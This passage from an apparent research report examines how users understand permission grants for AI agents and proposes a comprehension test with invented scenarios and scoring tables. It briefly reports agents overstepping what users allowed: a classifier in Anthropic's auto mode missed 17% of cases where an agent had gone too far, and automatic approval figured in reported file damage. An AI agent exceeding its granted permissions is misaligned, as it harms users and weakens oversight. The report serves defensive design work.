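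Wu and colleagues are more optimistic about learning from past answers. They trained a model that predicted permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy. It used only "always" and "never" answers, of which 5,244 allowed sharing and 2,319 refused it, so a program that allowed everything would have been right 69% of the time. With no earlier answers from the person, the model scored slightly lower than that, at 66.9%, but a few earlier answers raised its accuracy by more than ten points, so people's choices in the study were consistent enough to help with prediction.

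The two positions concern different kinds of answer. Wu's participants explicitly said "always" or "never", in a quiet setting, after a warning that the assistant might ask for too much. Users who approve a request during ordinary work aren't saying what they want next time. A model trained on answers to Claude Code's prompts could match 97% of them by approving everything, which would offer no protection. Wu and colleagues also want users to be able to correct the model and revoke earlier permissions.

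In an early test of Anthropic's auto mode, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, but Anthropic says a single approval doesn't establish a pattern.

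Even an explicit setting may not reflect a decision. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, a user complained that the "Enable Auto-review" box in an approval prompt was already ticked. Pressing "Run" with the box ticked approved the command and also switched the user's general run mode, so that low-risk commands would no longer need approval. Someone who replied agreed that this wasn't clear enough about consent and promised to pass the complaint to Cursor's team. A user who meant only to run one command would appear in Cursor's records as having chosen automatic review.

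### Saved rules that nobody counts out

Saved grants are better evidence of a lasting choice than single approvals, because they stay in a settings file. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had manually created a rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules such as `python:*`, which lets the agent run any Python program. Anthropic regards rules like `python:*` as essentially equivalent to allowing everything. It doesn't make clear whether the two percentages are of all active users or only of those with a rule, but such rules are common either way.

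One programmer could create `python:*` knowing that it allows any Python code to run, while another might think it only allows the project's own scripts. The settings file would look the same for both, just as the approval rate did for the careful and inattentive users. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure combines a mode that removes nearly all prompts with a button that may cover one command in one repository, so it can't show how many people chose each.

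Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 cases of reported damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which concludes that frequent and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. People rarely file a report when automatic approval works, so these cases can't show how often it leads to damage.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies a permanent "always allow" as the most common way that products reduce prompt fatigue. It rates this option the worst for long-term security among the common methods, because each click adds to what the agent may do. Whether the total keeps growing depends on how often people remove rules, and no company appears to have published that figure. The share of Claude Code users with a shell rule was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. This suggests that people add rules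 faster than they remove them, though new users with different habits could produce the same trend. Google users seldom reviewed their connected apps, and users of coding agents may review their rules just as rarely, although programmers are at least familiar with settings files.

A recent change makes forgotten rules harder to notice. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. Auto mode suspends very broad rules such as `python:*` so that its classifier can check those commands. Anthropic says the rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A programmer who created such a rule in June could work in auto mode all autumn without the rule having any effect. If the programmer then switched to manual approval to check every command in a delicate job, the old rule would let the agent run any Python program without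 asking.

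## How to test whether users understand the choices

The programmer whose old `python:*` rule came back into force may have planned for that or forgotten the rule existed. The settings file looks the same in both cases, but a researcher could tell them apart by asking, "You switch to manual approval, and the agent tries to run a Python script. What happens?" Someone who answers that the agent runs it without asking understands the rule.

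A product team could build a whole test from questions like this. After someone picks a grant, the team describes later events and has the person predict whether the agent will act, ask first or be blocked. The team then compares the predictions with what the product does. This is more informative than asking people how well they understand. Self-ratings of understanding barely differed between Yan's designs, even though protection did, and some practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported both full understanding and doubts about what their agents were doing.

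### What already exists

Nobody appears to have published this test as a whole. The series of predictions and the scoring are proposals, but most of the other parts come from fields that have long measured comprehension.

Tests of medicine labels are the closest model. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends giving people a label and an invented situation. In one example, Jennifer's son is eight years old and weighs 52 pounds, and the question is how many teaspoons of the drug she should give him. People have to apply the label to find the right answer, so the result doesn't depend on how clear they think it is.

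Safety signs are tested in a similar way. *Graphical symbols* (2014), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes a test in which each person sees one version of a symbol, with a phrase or photograph showing where it would appear, and writes down what it means, or "Don't know" if they can't tell.

*Evaluating the Usability of Privacy Choice Mechanisms* (Habib and Cranor, 2022) draws on earlier studies to define seven aspects of usability for privacy settings, including comprehension and the ability to reverse a decision. *Metrics for Success*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM about the same framework, describes two kinds of quiz, one given after people use a screen as they normally would, often in a hurry, and the other after they read it carefully.

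Researchers have also begun to test how well people understand agent approvals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared two displays of the same evidence about a pending action. People who saw the evidence organized around the action's consequences understood it better and decided faster than people who saw a log. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the sample was too small to show whether that difference was real. The consequence-based display did not explain when a permission would end.

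| Part of the test | Origin |
|---|---|
| Invented situations with a right answer | FDA |
| "I don't know" as a possible answer | FDA and ISO |
| One version of a label per person | ISO |
| Quizzes after hurried use and after careful reading | Communications of the ACM |
| Predicting "act", "ask" or "blocked" for a series of later events | New proposal |
| Separate counts of dangerous and costly errors | New proposal |
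| An answer key made by running the product | New proposal |

Single prediction questions do have a precedent, because Shen and colleagues asked phone users whether an app would request its permissions again.

### Five grants and seven events

Suppose Ben asks his agent at 10:00 on Monday to collect payment for an overdue invoice from a customer named Dana. The agent needs permission to email her a reminder. Ben can allow this once, for the session, for the task, for 24 hours or until he withdraws it. Whichever he picks, the permission covers only email to Dana's address.

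In this invented product, a session is one chat and ends when Ben closes the chat or the app. The task ends when Dana's payment arrives. If an action needs approval while the app is closed, the product blocks it instead of waiting for an answer.

Each row of the table below is a separate story that begins with Monday's approval and the first reminder, then shows what happens when the agent tries to send another email.

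| Event | One-time | Session | Task | 24 hours | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same action again: Monday 10:20, same chat, a second reminder to Dana | Ask | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| 2. New chat: Monday 11:00, another reminder about the same invoice | Ask | Ask | Act | Act | Act |
| 3. Restart: Monday 12:00, Ben has closed and reopened the app, another reminder | Ask | Ask | Act | Act | Act |
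| 4. Finished task: Monday 15:00, first chat still open, Dana has paid, a thank-you note | Ask | Act | Ask | Act | Act |
| 5. Next day: Tuesday 15:00, Ben closed the app overnight, invoice still unpaid, another reminder | Ask | Ask | Act | Ask | Act |
| 6. Scheduled run: Tuesday 03:00, app closed, an unrelated bookkeeping job sends Dana a statement | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Act | Act |
| 7. Another recipient: Monday 10:20, same chat, a copy to Dana's accountant | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |

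Events 2 and 3 have the same answers but can reveal different misunderstandings. Someone may know that a task grant carries over to a new chat and still think that restarting the app clears everything. The last row tests whether users understand what a permission covers, since someone could correctly predict when each permission ends and still think that the agent may write to anyone.

Each team has to fill in its own table because the entries depend on the product. For example, if old chats kept their permissions, as Michael and Roesner saw in Claude Cowork, a session grant would still work after a restart once Ben returned to the first chat.

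### Scoring the answers

A wrong prediction can go in either direction, and the consequences differ.

| Prediction | Agent acts | Agent asks | Product blocks the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Act" | Correct | Costly error | Costly error |
| "Ask" | Dangerous error | Correct | Mix-up |
| "Blocked" | Dangerous error | Mix-up | Correct |
| "I don't know" | Unsure | Unsure | Unsure |

Believing that a grant has ended when it hasn't is a dangerous error, because the person has no reason to withdraw it or check what the agent is doing. The opposite error, expecting freedom that the agent lacks, wastes time. Ben might go to lunch expecting the agent to send three reminders, but he will discover his mistake when he comes back to a prompt that has been waiting since 12:05.

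Suppose a respondent named Maya has the task grant.

| Event | Maya's prediction | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same action again | Act | Agent acts | Correct |
| 2. New chat | Ask | Agent acts | Dangerous error |
| 3. Restart | Act | Agent acts | Correct |
| 4. Finished task | Act | Agent asks | Costly error |
| 5. Next day | Ask | Agent acts | Dangerous error |
| 6. Scheduled run | Ask | Product blocks the action | Mix-up |
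| 7. Another recipient | Ask | Agent asks | Correct |

Maya gets three of seven right, or 43%. She thinks the agent needs new permission in two of the four events where it acts, so her dangerous error rate is 50%. She expects it to act alone in one of the three events where it can't, so her costly error rate is 33%.

The error rates need separate denominators because people have different chances to be wrong about each grant. Someone who answers "act" every time gets six of seven right for a standing grant and none right for a one-time grant. Nobody can make a dangerous error about the one-time grant in this table, because it never permits a second email. The team should assign grants at random for this part of the test, because if people chose their own, an average score would partly reflect which ones they had picked.

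Maya's mistakes also suggest that she thinks the permission belongs to the first chat and lapses overnight. To confirm this, the team has to ask her why she gave each answer. The FDA recommends such follow-up questions because people can guess. Someone guessing among three outcomes will be right a third of the time.

### The answer key and the questions

The team should establish the right answers by staging all 35 combinations of grant and event on the version that participants will use, because the documentation may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues confirmed on three real agent systems that permissions could still be exploited after the situation that justified them had changed. Matching actions to approvals more finely reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

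If a language model reviews some actions, the team should test each combination many times. If the agent acts in 14 of 20 runs and asks first in the other six, there is no right answer for users to predict. The team would have to make the product more consistent before testing whether users understand it.

Test questions should say that the agent *tries* to send an email, because an agent with permission may still decide not to send it. They also shouldn't hint at the answer. "Can the agent still email Dana even though Ben has closed the app?" suggests that the answer is surprising. A more neutral version is "Ben closes the app and opens it again. The agent tries to email Dana. What happens?"

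The FDA advises against questions that teach people how to answer later ones, but this is hard to avoid here. People who see a list of seven events learn that restarts and new chats might matter, even if they had never thought about either. Starting with an open question, "When will this permission end?", and recording the answer before showing any events partly solves this. The events should then appear in a different order for each person.

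The FDA also excludes questions about what people intend to do, because comprehension tests don't predict behavior. A question like "Would you press this button?" therefore belongs in a separate study. A comprehension test can still ask users what the agent will do, because their answers can be right or wrong.

### Finding labels worth testing

Before comparing labels, the team needs to know whether people think in the product's categories. About 20 interviews might be enough to start. Participants would see a permission prompt and explain in their own words what it allows and when the permission ends.

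The team could then run a card sort, a common interface design technique in which participants sort cards into groups and name each group. Each card would describe a later action, such as "another reminder to Dana in a new chat", and participants would group the actions they think one permission should cover. If most people group actions by invoice, regardless of chat, a permission tied to a chat will need more explanation than one tied to a task. The participants' group names may also make better labels than the team's own.

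A method from symbol testing can quickly screen out weak labels. Under ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2001), an earlier edition of the standard, participants learn what a symbol is supposed to mean and estimate what percentage of the population would understand it. *Exploring the Use of Pictograms in Privacy Agreements* used this method for privacy icons. Icons with estimates below 47% failed, those above 87% passed, and those in between needed a comprehension test.

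For permissions, this method should only be used to rule out labels. People who already know that a session ends with the chat may find "this session" more obvious than it is, so a high estimate from them is weak evidence that newcomers would understand it.

### "This session" or "until you close this chat"?

The main comparison shows a random half of participants the label "Allow for this session" and the other half "Allow until you close this chat" for the same permission. The product behaves identically for both groups, so any difference in their predictions comes from the wording or from chance.

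Participants should see the permission prompt while they are doing another task. In *Okay, whatever*, Habib, Li and colleagues (2022) showed each participant one of 12 cookie consent designs during a shopping task on a prototype website, then surveyed them about it. In a study of agent permissions, the task could be choosing a flight or checking invoices. Participants would respond to the prompt partway through the task, then answer the prediction questions once the prompt is no longer on screen.

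Other participants would read the prompt carefully first and keep it on the screen while they answer. As Communications of the ACM points out, people who don't understand a choice when paying attention are unlikely to understand it in a rush. If careful readers fail, the team should change the wording. If only hurried users fail, better wording may not help much, and the product might need to show the grant again later or default to a shorter one.

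The longer label will probably do better on the new-chat and restart events, because it describes when the permission ends. It may not help after the task is finished, because someone could read "until you close this chat" and still assume that the agent loses its permission once Dana has paid. The team should name the event that matters most to it before collecting any answers. Otherwise, it could pick whichever event favored the new label.

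The label must also be accurate. If a product restores permissions when a user reopens an old chat, the label "until you close this chat" would teach the wrong rule. Users who understood the label better would make more dangerous errors, because they would expect the permission to have ended for good.

### Separating breadth from lifetime

People may treat a longer permission as a broader one. To test this, the team can vary the two independently.

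| | Ends with the chat | Lasts until withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Dana only | "Email Dana until you close this chat" | "Email Dana until you turn this off" |
| All contacts | "Email any contact until you close this chat" | "Email any contact until you turn this off" |

Each person sees one of the four labels and predicts what the agent will do in the restart event and in the event with the accountant, who is also in Ben's contacts. Only the label's row determines whether the agent may email the accountant. If people who see a label from the right-hand column are more likely to expect the email, the permission's lifetime has affected their beliefs about its breadth. "Always allow" could cause the same confusion, since "always" might mean "at any time" or "in every case".

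### Choosing a grant for a goal

This part tests whether participants can find the right button, which is different from predicting what a button does. Participants read that "Ben wants the agent to keep reminding Dana until she pays, and then to stop," and choose from the full set of grants. Because the goal is fixed, the task grant is the best answer whatever the participant would prefer.

The team would write at least one goal for each grant and record whether a wrong choice was too wide or too narrow. If a participant correctly predicted everything the standing grant would allow but still chose it for Ben because its button was the largest, that would suggest a problem with the layout rather than the label.

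The same experiment could test a preview like the one Yan recommends. One group would see only the buttons, and the other would also see a line such as "The agent can email Dana tomorrow without asking". If the preview reduces dangerous errors without making people much slower, the product should include it.

### After many prompts, and a week later

To measure the effect of habituation, the team can have people approve 40 prompts while they work through a realistic job. Most of the prompts let the agent email Dana until the chat closes, but one lets it email her until the user turns the permission off. Just after that prompt, the screen clears and the participant says what they allowed and when the permission ends.

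Half the participants, chosen at random, should see the unusual prompt fifth, and the rest should see it thirty-fifth. Then, unlike in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, people who click faster wouldn't distort the comparison, as long as nearly everyone finishes.

Testing memory takes a longer study, in which the same people return a week later. They would list the permissions they think the agent still has, predict a few more events and try to withdraw one grant. The team would record whether they found the control, removed the right grant and knew what would continue afterward, such as an email already waiting to go out. A team using a research prototype may have to build this control first, since Michael and Roesner found that few prototypes have one.

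### Who should take part, and how many

An agent meant for the public needs testers who don't write software. Programmers may know from experience that an application's settings can survive a restart, and they may read "session" in a technical sense that other people don't share. If both groups use the product, the team should test both and report their results separately.

The FDA recommends including anyone who might use the product, with few exclusions, and enough people with limited reading skills to study them as a group. It advises measuring those skills directly because education level is an unreliable substitute. Labels should ideally be readable at a fourth- or fifth-grade level, which might rule out "revoke" and "authorization". An interviewer can read the questions aloud so that people who understand the button don't fail because they have trouble reading the question.

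The number of people depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a proportion *p* within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a team needs:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

If a team expects 85% of users to answer correctly and wants a margin of error of 5 percentage points, it needs to test about 196 people (*n* = 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025).

Comparing labels requires a different calculation. Suppose 60% of people understand "this session" and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 75% with the new wording. With *p*₁ = 0.60, *p*₂ = 0.75 and an average *p̄* = 0.675, the number in each group is:

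*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

This gives 152 people per group. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the study would detect a true difference of this size four times out of five. The FDA's guidance on label tests accepts power between 80% and 90%.

| Aim | People needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate 85% within 5 points, for one grant | 196 |
| The same, separately for programmers and others | 392 |
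| The same for five grants, with different people for each | 980 |
| Compare 60% with 75%, with 80% power | 304 |
| Compare 60% with 75%, with 90% power | 406 |
| Have 196 people left a week later if a third drop out | 294 at the start |

These figures assume one answer per person for each result. If 28 people each answer seven questions, their 196 answers give a much less reliable estimate than single answers from 196 people, because one person's answers tend to be correlated. The experiment with four labels needs fewer people than two separate experiments, because each person counts in the comparisons of both breadth and lifetime. With 76 people per label, 304 people give 152 on each side of both comparisons.

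A small company may not be able to afford all this, but 20 interviews can still reveal a label that most people misread. They can't establish that 85% of users understand a label. Even with 50 people, the margin of error around a result of 85% is about 10 points either way.

### Is 85% the right pass mark?

The 85% figure comes from safety symbols. The American National Standards Institute's *Criteria for Safety Symbols* (2011) describes how an earlier revision replaced, removed or demoted symbols that had not reached the required 85% recognition. The standard discourages multiple-choice tests, which tend to measure comprehension less accurately because they limit people's answers. An 85% score is therefore easier to reach when users choose from "act", "ask" or "blocked" than when they answer an open question.

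Researchers also quote a lower mark of 67% and credit it to ISO. *Pharmaceutical indication pictograms for low literacy viewers* cites the 2014 standard on testing symbols, while *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* cites a different ISO standard. But the 2014 standard specifies a test method and leaves the required score to the bodies that adopt symbols. The choice of mark makes a large difference in the fiberboard study, where 13 signs, or 59% of those tested, reached 67% but only five reached 85%.

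Neither number transfers easily to permissions. A sign usually has one message, whereas understanding a grant means knowing how it applies to each later event. If 85% of people got each of the seven events right, and their answers were independent, only 32% would get all seven right (0.85⁷). The true figure would be higher, because people who understand one event are more likely to understand the others. Still, a product could pass on every event and leave many users with at least one mistake.

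A companion rule for symbols is more useful. According to the *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol*, a draft of the ANSI standard recommended at least 85% correct answers and at most 5% "critical confusions", which are misreadings that could put someone in danger. The protocol also warns that some messages are very unlikely to reach this level. For permissions, the dangerous error most closely matches a critical confusion, and giving it a separate limit would keep a good average from hiding it.

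The FDA's approach fits permissions best because it has no universal pass mark. The company chooses the most important messages in advance and sets a target for each according to the harm a mistake could cause. A label passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the target. With 196 people and an 85% target, about 90% would have to answer correctly.

A product team could set a strict limit on errors about permission to spend money and a looser one on errors about permission to read public web pages. To be confident that fewer than 5% of people make a dangerous error about payments, the team could accept no more than three such errors among 196 participants. That standard is demanding, but with a million users, a 5% error rate would mean 50,000 people think an agent can no longer spend their money when it can.

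One argument against any pass mark is that a team could meet it by offering only one-time grants, which most people would probably understand, and then showing users too many prompts. Reporting the number of prompts alongside the score would expose this. A team could also choose easy events for the test, which fixing the events in advance would prevent. Communications of the ACM notes that there is no recognized industry standard for privacy choices, so for now each team has to set its own pass mark and justify it.

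Even a label that passes a comprehension test may not change what people do. Someone can know that a grant is permanent and choose it anyway because it is late and they want to go home. ISO's 2001 edition warns that understanding a sign doesn't ensure that people obey it, and the FDA treats the study of actual use as separate.

### Five options or fewer?

The argument for five options is that people's needs differ, so a shorter list may leave some without a suitable choice. *PrivacySIM* reports that preferences in the study of an imagined assistant varied widely between people, and that the same person might share location with one app but not another. In Li and colleagues' ConLeash study, 15 of 16 participants preferred that system, which has more precise options, to the ordinary buttons. But those options added choices about breadth, and people may not want more choices about lifetime.

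The argument for fewer options is that users must learn when each permission ends and how that differs from the others. They learn those differences slowly from experience, as with Ana's mailbox. Five buttons also take longer to read than three. A product with three options could offer "just this once", "until this job is done" and "until I turn it off", which cover a wide range of needs without using the word "session".

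An experiment could compare the two sets. Each participant gets a goal, chooses a grant from one of the sets and predicts what will happen later. Researchers then compare the share of each group who both choose the best grant for the goal and understand when it ends. For both groups, the best grant means the best of the original five. The numbers below are invented.

| | Five options | Three options |
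|---|---|---|
| Choose the best grant for the goal | 75% | 60% |
| Of those, predict its ending correctly | 60% | 80% |
| Do both | 45% | 48% |

In this example, five options help more people find a suitable grant, but people understand them less well, which cancels the advantage. Five would be better if more people both found a suitable grant and understood it, with no increase in dangerous errors. Three would be better if about as many people or more did both and dangerous errors fell, even if people said they liked having five.

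The mix of goals in the test could decide which set of buttons does better. If a third of the goals require access for exactly 24 hours, users with the smaller set will fail all of them. If none do, the 24-hour button can only cause confusion. The team should therefore take its goals from the jobs people give the agent, in roughly the same proportions. If it finds that a time limit is worth offering for payments but not for email, the number of buttons should depend on the action.
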